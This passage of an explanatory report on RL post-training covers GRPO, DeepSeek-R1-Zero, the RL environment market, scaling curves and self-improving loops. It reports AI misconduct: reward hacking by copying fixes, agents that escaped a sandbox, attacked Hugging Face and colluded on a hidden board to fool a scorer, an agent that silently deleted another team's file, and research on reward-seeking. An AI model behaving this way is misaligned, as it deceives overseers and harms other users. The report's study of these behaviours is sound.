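A program can score some answers by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or by running code against a set of tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, favours these verifiable rewards wherever they are available. A program gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is harder to exploit than a reward model trained to approximate human preferences.

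A correct answer should count for more on a hard question than on an easy one, so RL needs some idea of what score to expect. The algorithm behind InstructGPT got this from an additional network, which is often about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation, which uses the average score of several attempts at the same question. Each attempt with score r gets an "advantage", which determines the direction and strength of the update:

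A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at a problem, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and gets 2 correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong attempt gets −0.58. Other results would give these advantages:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
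|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rare successes and rare failures both have a strong effect on the weights. If all the attempts at a question pass or all fail, the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it, so the most useful problems are those the model solves some of the time. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a study of small language models, the researchers had to start RL from one of their weaker models because a stronger one already got top scores, leaving no differences within a group to learn from.

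The update raises or lowers the probability of every token in an attempt according to that attempt's advantage. So if a model makes an error halfway through, notices it and reaches the correct answer, training reinforces both the error and the correction. The steps that usually lead to correct answers stand out only over many attempts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that teams therefore sample many attempts per question. Teams also limit how far one update can move a token's probability.

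Several teams have since changed the formula. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it drops the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If 2 of 8 attempts were correct, the correct ones would have an advantage of +0.75 and the others −0.25.

### What emerged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained an experimental model called R1-Zero to test how much automatic checks alone could improve a model. The team took a pretrained model, skipped the usual fine-tuning, and instructed it to write out its reasoning before its answer. Half of the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and half on whether the response followed the required format. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. The team avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking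 in long runs. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7 per cent. The model's reasoning also grew steadily longer, and the model began to check its work, go back over earlier steps and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not trained it on examples of how to do this. In the middle of an algebra problem, it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often.

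Training probably made checking more common because attempts that included some checking were correct more often. People also contributed to the change. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and both accuracy and length jumped.

These abilities may not have been entirely new. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematical and programming text, including some web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero had probably seen many examples of people and machines correcting themselves. DeepSeek concludes that pretrained models already have much of the potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute can bring it out. Even so, a model that solves 78 per cent of these problems on a single try is far more useful than one that solves 16 per cent.

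R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model had limited skill in writing and answering general questions. The team began work on R1, the released version, by fine-tuning a model to imitate a few thousand readable examples of reasoning. The result followed instructions much better than R1-Zero, scoring 71.7 per cent on a standard test compared with 46.6, but its AIME accuracy was lower, at 59.0 per cent. DeepSeek attributes the weaker reasoning to the small number of examples. Another round of RL raised AIME accuracy to 74.0 per cent, recovering most of the loss.

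DeepSeek then added reward models for helpfulness and safety. An earlier DeepSeek model supplied the preferences for the helpfulness model by judging each pair of answers four times with the order shuffled. The team used these preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### How models made in 2026 combine the three

The most detailed public accounts of recent training come from developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose less, and their methods may differ. In the open-weight developers' accounts, teams generally use automatic checks where they can, and use reward models or AI judges elsewhere.

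The chipmaker NVIDIA has arranged RL training in several ways. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes RL with verifiable rewards across many kinds of task, then a separate stage for software engineering, where attempts take much longer, and finally RLHF to improve the model's manner and its ability to follow instructions. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single verifiable-reward stage that covered even chat and safety. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), verifiable rewards and RLHF run at the same time, and the system sends each attempt to the appropriate checker or reward model.

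*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the developers skipped RLHF because every prompt in the RL data had a clear automatic check and a reward model would only have added noise. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), by contrast, describes a reward model for tasks that can't be checked automatically, which compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. People's preferences can still enter through the data used to train such a reward model. During that training, the developers also penalise the reward model for reaching the right verdict through faulty reasoning.

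A rubric can make an open-ended task partly checkable by breaking "is this a good answer?" into smaller questions. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), the model makes eight attempts at each prompt, and GPT-5.4 Mini judges each attempt against a list of criteria. The main criteria are weighted 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 by importance, and certain mistakes lower the score. For example, if three criteria have weights of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3, an answer that meets the first two and makes none of the listed mistakes scores 1.6 out of 1.9, or 0.84. The training program can then compare the eight scores as it would compare right and wrong answers to a maths problem.

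*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) takes AI feedback furthest by having the model being trained judge its own answers. DeepSeek uses rules and tests for tasks that are easy to check, and the model judges the rest using rubrics. RL improves its judging along with its answers, and DeepSeek reports that this needs only a minimal set of human annotations. The risk is that a model judging its own work will miss the mistakes it tends to make.

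DeepSeek also now uses RL to train more than ten specialist models for V4, in fields such as mathematics and programming, instead of trying to teach one model everything in a single RL run. It then merges the specialists into the final model by distillation. The final model writes its own attempts and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist would give to each token.

### From judging answers to writing checks

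Each human judgement now supports far more training. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. Anthropic's 16 principles guided 182,831 comparisons, and R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts without anyone judging each one. Someone still had to provide the questions and a reliable way to check the answers.

DeepSeek's maths data for R1 consisted of 26,000 exam and competition problems with known answers. Thousands of programming problems had no public tests, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate tests for them. The team discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, then chose from the rest the tests that caught incorrect solutions. The model did much of the test writing, but the checks depended on contest problems and on solutions already known to be right or wrong.

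People therefore now apply their judgement before the attempts begin, when they write principles, choose tasks and design checks. Mistakes at this stage can do more damage, because an error in an answer key affects every attempt at that question, while a contractor who misreads two answers spoils only a few comparisons. The available checks also influence what a model practises. For example, DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it was too difficult to determine whether they were correct.

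## What do people still supply to reinforcement learning?

Choosing tasks and writing the checks that grade them has become an industry, and much of what it sells is RL environments. An environment consists of the actions a model can take and what those actions affect, such as files or a website. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. A maths problem barely needs an environment, since the model only has to write an answer, but filing an expense report may need a working copy of a company's accounting software.

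### Inside one environment

Suppose a free calendar program skips 29 February. A user reports the problem, and a volunteer fixes it and adds two tests to make sure it stays fixed. Years later, an AI company can restore the code to the moment before the fix and have a model solve the problem again. The environment and its task have these parts:

| Part | In this example | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
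| Code | The calendar program just before the fix | Volunteers |
| Instruction | The description of the missing day | The user and the volunteer |
| Tools | Commands to read files, edit them and run programs | Engineers at the AI company or a supplier |
| Set-up | A sealed-off system with the right software installed | A language model writes the installation steps |
| Grader | The two new tests and all the older ones | Volunteers write the tests, engineers the program that runs them |

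*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how tasks are made in bulk for SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks. The process starts with about 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, from 30,000 projects. Filters keep those that the project accepted, that explain the problem well enough and that add or change tests. A language model reads each project's set-up files and writes the installation steps. A program then runs the tests before and after the fix. At least one test must fail before the fix, all the failing tests must pass after it, and every test that passed before must still pass. Just under 5 per cent of the pull requests meet these conditions, which leaves 21,336 tasks.

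Most of the people who worked on these environments did not know it. Private code is harder to get, and Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring defunct startups just for their code.

Few other jobs leave behind a program that can tell good work from bad. Preparing a tax return, for example, doesn't produce one. For work like this, AI developers copy the software that people use, and specialist contractors write the tasks, expected solutions and scoring rules.

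### What the work costs

In early 2026 Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and startups that build training environments for Epoch AI's newsletter. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, although a few complex software tasks cost up to $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost about $300,000, but one copy may support hundreds of tasks. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Customers who want exclusive use pay four or five times as much.

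Mechanize, a company that builds software-engineering environments, estimates that a lab uses about $2,400 of compute on each task during training. The company has an interest in a high figure, which makes expensive tasks look like good value. Still, if the figure is about right, a lab that saves $1,000 by buying a badly made task could waste more than twice that in compute.

Total spending is much less clear. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and predicts that labs' total spending will grow three to five times into 2026. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers.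 Twelve contracts at $1 million a quarter would come to $48 million a year, which is closer to Wing VC's estimate than to the $1 billion under discussion.

Large sums also go through the firms that recruit experts. Mercor supplies AI companies with engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists (Dina 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent came from companies that make general-purpose models. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Mercor's revenue reached a yearly rate of $3 billion by the end of October, up from $760 million ten months earlier. These gross figures include the money Mercor pays its contractors. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced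 that investors had put in another $750 million and valued the company at $20 billion (Foody 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

Surge AI, a rival, uses more than a million gig workers. In August 2026 it advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for engineers, lawyers, doctors and finance specialists, according to Contrary Research. Surge began by selling labelled data but now markets environments as its biggest product.

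Compute still costs far more than any of this. Mercor's yearly revenue is about a third of what Anthropic alone now spends on compute in a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control as the bottleneck. One founder said that finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher worried about contractors who secretly use language models to do the work. People also make plenty of mistakes themselves. Contrary Research describes how Surge rechecked a Google dataset of Reddit comments, which workers in India had labelled by emotion, and found 30 per cent of the labels severely wrong. Surge charges high prices for careful labelling, so it had a reason to look for errors, but it is hard to dispute that one worker was wrong to mark "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love.

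### Finding the right difficulty

A task also has to suit the model that will attempt it, because training needs both passes and failures to compare. If each attempt passes with probability p, the chance that n attempts include at least one pass and one failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

When a model's pass rate on a task is 2 per cent, eight attempts include both successes and failures only 15 per cent of the time. Sixty-four attempts raise that to 73 per cent but use about eight times the compute. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

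A task with a pass rate of zero may be very hard, or it may be impossible because of a missing file or a wrong answer key. To check which, a supplier can ask a second expert to solve it without seeing the solution. Some tasks with a zero pass rate are still worth keeping because the model may begin to solve them later in training. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time.

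Tasks therefore become too easy as models improve, and people have to write harder ones. The copied software stays useful longer, and Kourabi and Patel report that labs reuse it for later models. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that subject knowledge and long experience with current models mattered more for writing tasks than machine learning skill. A heavy user of coding agents, for example, may know better than an AI researcher where the agents still fail.

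### Why graders need so many revisions

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. In the calendar example, the project's stored history may still contain the volunteer's fix, which the model can copy to pass the tests and get full marks. This has happened on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of bug-fixing tasks. An engineer can delete the later history, but the model may then find the fix on the web, so the next version has to block access to it there too. One founder said that checking against reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

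Hard tasks make this worse. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 2 per cent of its attempts and gets away with cheating in another 0.8 per cent. Cheating then accounts for 29 per cent of the attempts that training reinforces, even though the model rarely cheats.

A more dramatic case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they escaped from a system that was supposed to keep them offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Because this was a test, the cheating did not directly train the agents, but a similar failure during training could reinforce the behaviour.

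In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began regularly publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

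GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

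A model with a low score may still cheat often in other conditions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the agents had heard that work passing the visible tests was acceptable, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Catching cheats offered little protection once other agents could see them, as 34 per cent of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat.

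Cheats are also hard to count reliably, because both human inspectors and AI judges make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by planting loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a dependable count for the planted loopholes, but a grader's designers also have to worry about loopholes they didn't think of.

### How much of this work is passing to machines?

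Machines already make many of the coding tasks. SWE-rebench still needs bugs that people once fixed, but SWE-smith makes its own. According to Kourabi and Patel, a language model adds subtle errors to working functions or undoes old fixes, while simple programs delete loops or swap the branches of a conditional. SWE-smith also combines small bugs into harder tasks. It keeps only bugs that break at least one existing test, so it still depends on code and tests that already exist.

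Outside code, models do much of the judging. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that people still wrote most of the rubrics these models apply. A few companies were trying to have models write the rubrics too, and Kourabi and Patel expected the results to improve.

Models can also build whole environments. An employee of a frontier company at Toner and colleagues' July 2025 workshop was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand of them, far more than he could have made himself. At the prices above, a thousand tasks from a supplier would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. Toner and colleagues do not report how many of his environments were any good. A researcher told Barber and Denain that people often use AI to make buggy copies of websites, and that many of the resulting environments are useless.

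There is a good case that the human share will keep shrinking. Wherever a program can check a step, a model can attempt it many times and a company can discard the failures, as SWE-rebench does with 95 per cent of its candidates. Finding tasks of the right difficulty mostly requires running the model. Companies with popular products can turn their users' work into tasks without hiring anyone to invent them. Even Mercor, whose business is human expertise, spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to Foody.

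Foody nevertheless argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. The United States has more than 800 occupations, and doing a job well often depends on how a particular company works, which a model can't know in advance. Foody has a financial interest in this view because he sells such knowledge, but Mercor's revenue roughly quadrupled in ten months while models were improving quickly.

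Coding offers some evidence that human work will move to things that are harder to check. Tests can show that a bug is fixed, but not whether the new code will be easy to maintain. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests even though some involve better engineering decisions. As more models pass the tests, engineering judgement becomes a larger part of what they still have to learn.

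Labs could spend more on experts even as machines do more of the work on each task, if they buy enough additional tasks in harder subjects. Mercor's growth shows only that total spending on experts is rising, so it is weak evidence about the share of the work people do.

Checking that a grader rewards the right thing is probably the hardest part to hand over to machines. If one model writes the task, the grader and the review of the grader, it can make the same mistake in all three. In Gray Swan's file-deletion scenario, a grader that measured only free space would have given the agent full marks, so someone had to consider the other team to catch the problem.

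## How much further progress can reinforcement learning buy?

Once a company has good tasks and graders, it has to decide how much compute to use for training on them. The early returns to RL were large. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's score on a maths competition from 16 to 78 per cent with about 100,000 GPU-hours of RL (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75 per cent of the model's pretraining compute. That share is small enough for a company to consider using ten or a hundred times more, but whether it should depends on how quickly the returns fall.

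### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues found that in a stable training run, the share of attempts that pass rises with compute along a predictable curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute used so far and R is the pass rate at that point. R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches but never reaches. M is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B is the steepness of the curve.

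Suppose a model starts at 0.2, with a ceiling of 0.6, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1. It can gain at most 0.4. It makes half of that gain by 10,000 GPU-hours, three-quarters by 30,000 and nine-tenths by 90,000. The table compares this recipe with a steeper one and with one that improves sooner but has a lower ceiling.

| GPU-hours | Original recipe | Steepness of 2 | Midpoint of 3,000, ceiling of 0.5 |
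|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 30,000 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 90,000 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 270,000 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The recipe that improves faster at first leads at 10,000 GPU-hours but falls behind the original recipe after 18,000. A company that compared them only in short runs would pick the one that ends up worse.

To find out which choices matter in practice, Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly training a model with 8 billion weights on maths problems with known answers. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems kept out of training, and the team fitted the curve to the results. The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the results of the second half.

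Some choices raised the ceiling. The software that generates attempts and the software that updates the weights give slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the updates. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and a different rule for limiting the size of updates also raised it. Other choices, including the order of the problems, penalties for long answers and the way the team normalised scores, mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. Having some chips keep generating attempts while others updated the weights also reduced idle time and sped up learning.

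The curve describes one model, one recipe and one set of about 53,000 problems, which the model attempted repeatedly, so it does not establish a limit for RL in general. A larger model reached a higher pass rate. New problems could also help, although someone has to make them.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play the computer games Starpilot and Craftax. Average scores were hard to extrapolate, so the team rated the agents like chess players, counting a win for whichever agent scored higher on the same version of the game. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 rating points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual chess scale, a 224-point lead means winning about 78 per cent of the time. Trends from small runs accurately predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times the compute.

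This doesn't contradict the curve with a ceiling, because ratings, unlike pass rates, have no maximum. But in Craftax, the best network size sometimes fell as compute rose, and Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment. A company that moves from maths to, say, tax advice can't assume its old curve still applies.

### New abilities or better reliability?

One would expect a ceiling if RL mainly teaches a model to do reliably what it already does occasionally. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how this could work with an equation inspired by population genetics, in which the average reward rises at a rate proportional to the spread of scores among attempts at the same task. If a task is pass-or-fail and the model passes with probability p, the spread is √(p(1 − p)). That is 0.5 when half the attempts pass but only about 0.1 when 99 per cent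 do. Learning therefore slows as the model masters the tasks it can sometimes do, and it still learns nothing from tasks it always fails, because their spread is zero.

The Beam team fitted the equation's one constant to a single run, then used the equation to predict gains across 318 runs. The predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. In this account, reward levels off near the starting model's pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts.

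Pass@k is also the main measure in a dispute about whether RL adds abilities at all. Suppose a pretrained model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After RL, it solves eight of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other two. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5 to 72 per cent. But with 256 attempts per problem, the original model would almost certainly solve all ten, while the trained model would solve only eight.

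Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in "Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (2025). The RL-trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but their base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but had not expanded the range of problems they could solve. Some of the base models' successes after many attempts may have been luck. Answers in the AIME competition, which was one of the tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time.

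In "ProRL" (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including maths, code and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The range of problems it could solve grew most on tasks where the original had been weakest.

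Later work suggests that both effects are real. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours of RL on three models and compared easy problems with hard ones. In the main experiments, the starting model solved the easy problems in 30 to 60 per cent of attempts and the hard ones in at most about 6 per cent. On easy problems, extra attempts per problem mainly made the model more consistent. On hard problems, they helped it find rare successes, and training then increased the number of problems it could solve at all. The benefit of more attempts levelled off in both cases, and Cheng and colleagues expect this whenever the model and problem set are fixed.

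Evidence from inside the networks suggests that RL mostly brings out existing abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks features, which are patterns of internal activity, before and after training. The changes were small and occurred mostly in formatting-related features in the later layers. Adjusting those features directly recovered around 80 per cent of RL's gain. That leaves about a fifth unexplained, and a longer run on harder tasks might change the network more.

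The distinction between new abilities and greater reliability also matters less for long tasks. Suppose a job has 100 steps, all of which must go right. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes the job in 0.6 per cent of attempts. At 99.5 per cent per step, it finishes 61 per cent of the time, even though it may have learned nothing new about any step. For research automation, that gain in reliability could matter as much as a new ability.

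### Ord's case that RL scales badly

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asks how much compute these gains require. He compares RL compute with inference compute, which a model uses when it answers. More inference compute usually means a longer chain of reasoning before the answer.

Ord's main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show AIME scores rising from about 20 to 80 per cent with 100 times more inference compute, and from about 33 to 66 per cent with 100 times more RL compute. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so the same improvement takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concludes that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute. The scores imply a figure nearer 4,000-fold, but they are approximate, and a later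 graph covering both o1 and its successor o3 implies about 7,000-fold.

He checks the pattern against newer models. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute.

For a while, poor returns hardly mattered because RL was such a small part of the total. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and a company keeps multiplying its RL compute by ten:

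| RL compute | Total training compute | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

Scaling up RL adds little to the total cost of training while RL uses much less compute than pretraining. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord estimated in November 2025 that RL compute had already grown about a million-fold while at most doubling the cost of training. He also estimated that it would take another million-fold increase to match the gain from one generation of GPT models to the next, when pretraining compute grew about 100-fold. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps from cheap RL before these gains ended.

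He also argues that most of the benefit of early RL came from teaching models to use much longer chains of reasoning, about 30 times longer in one comparison between two Claude models. Training is a one-time cost, but the company pays for the extra reasoning tokens every time someone uses the model.

Ord gives a possible reason for the poor returns in a companion essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, each token gives the model up to 16 bits of information to learn from, falling to perhaps 3 bits late in training. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail score gives at most 1 bit for the whole attempt, which may run to 10,000 or a million tokens. If only 2 per cent of attempts pass, the average falls to 0.14 bits per attempt, because failure is already nearly certain.

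This explains why RL takes so much compute, but not fully why its returns fall so fast. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining, its curve would start further to the right but could be just as steep. The curve flattens only if the inefficiency gets worse during training, as it does when attempts grow longer. Ord also grants that a bit about whether an attempt succeeded may be worth far more than a bit about the wording of a hasty web comment.

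### How strong are the replies?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that new abilities often require long, expensive answers at first but then become cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch roughly estimates that costs across tasks fall five- to tenfold a year. At the top of that range, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

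One reason is distillation, which turns a frontier model's long, expensive answers into training data for smaller models. Companies also train models to reason more concisely, and chips and software are improving. These savings may be somewhat exaggerated, since distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use. The savings also don't help the first user, who still pays $50,000.

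Epoch also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's graphs have few data points, and outsiders can't see many of the details that affect such trends. The comparisons between models are also uncertain, because o1, o3 and GPT-5 may differ in pretraining, data and RL methods as well as in RL compute. Ord infers the size of GPT-5's RL run from its performance, so GPT-5 isn't independent evidence for the trend.

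Better methods could change the answer a great deal. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of the method DeepSeek used for R1. If a frontier company doubled the slope of OpenAI's RL line, Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to about 100, and RL would scale as well as inference. The experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the gain may not carry over to frontier models. But they do show that the ratio depends on the training method, so a figure measured on one company's early models doesn't apply to RL in general.

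Ord's accounting is harder to dispute than his ratio because it holds however steep the curve is. A company can increase RL's share of training compute only until RL uses nearly all of it. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as total training compute, and the rest of the improvement has to come from better tasks and algorithms.

### How much training compute goes to RL now?

Companies mostly keep secret how close they are to that point. The firmest figure is still the 3.75 per cent for R1-Zero, a model from January 2025. At the launch of Grok 4 in July of that year, xAI showed a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining, which would make it about half of the total. In November, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level but were probably close. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel described the labs as "laser focused" on scaling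 RL compute but did not give a share.

This limited evidence shows that RL's share of training compute rose from a few per cent to perhaps half at one company. It doesn't establish a typical share for 2026. The share could be well above half at some companies, and a launch chart is much weaker evidence than an account of the training a company ran.

Even an exact total for RL compute would not show how the compute was divided. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) splits it into generating attempts, updating the model and grading. In experiments with a small model, the runs that earned the most reward used about 72 per cent of their compute for updates when simple rules did the grading. When another model graded the reasoning, that share was about 44 per cent, partly because the grader used compute too. Two companies could therefore report the same RL total but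 get quite different amounts of learning from it. Wilhelm and Kao recommend that developers publish the split.

### What varied training strengthens

If more compute on the same tasks stops producing gains, the obvious response is to train on more kinds of task, but Ord thinks RL is weakest at building broad skills. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining on text about a wide range of subjects produced much broader skills, and Ord suspects that RL will mostly deepen the skills companies choose to train.

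Varied training may also spread habits that nobody chose. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduced a mathematical framework for measuring how habits spread. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. The framework describes the training pressures that make a behavioural tendency more or less common during RL. Variety may itself be such a pressure, favouring strategies that work across many environments.

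Suppose a company has compute for 100,000 attempts, split evenly among its training environments. With ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in at most 10,000 attempts. With a thousand environments, that falls to 100. A strategy that works everywhere can earn reward in all 100,000 attempts in both cases. Such strategies include checking one's work, but also working out what the grader rewards and producing it.

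Researchers call the latter reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier toy model, hypothesizes that more varied RL makes it more likely. In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough. Reward-seeking would make RL's gains look larger than they are, because scores would rise fastest where the AI being trained had learned to satisfy the grader, including by reward hacking.

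There is some evidence of this in a real model. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that work published in July 2026 found that production RL increases reward-seeking. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of one RL run and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader would reward.

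The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL with verifiable rewards. The two models were trained very differently, so both results may be right. It remains unclear how much variety, or how much RL, it takes before a model starts working for the grader.

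## Can an AI system improve itself in a closed loop?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, people prepare each round of training and decide what to do with the result. In a closed loop, a program runs many rounds of improvement without anyone approving each change. Almost all such systems repeat the same steps:

1. Propose a change to some part of the system.
2. Run the changed version.
3. Test it.
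4. Keep it if it does well enough, and otherwise discard it.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a stricter design, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the rewrite would help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) explains why nobody can do this for agents built on language models. A tool for running tests, for example, might help one agent and hinder another, and the only way to find out is to try it. Today's loops therefore use tests instead of proofs, which makes them practical but lets them accept harmful changes.

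People still decide a great deal before a loop starts:

| What the loop changes | System | What people held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go against itself | The rules of Go, the network's design, the learning method |
| Weights | Absolute Zero and R-Zero, which write their own problems | The learning method, the rules for rewarding a problem |
| Weights | SEAL, which writes its own training data | The test questions, the method for rewarding good data |
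| Architecture | Neural architecture search | The menu of parts, the test |
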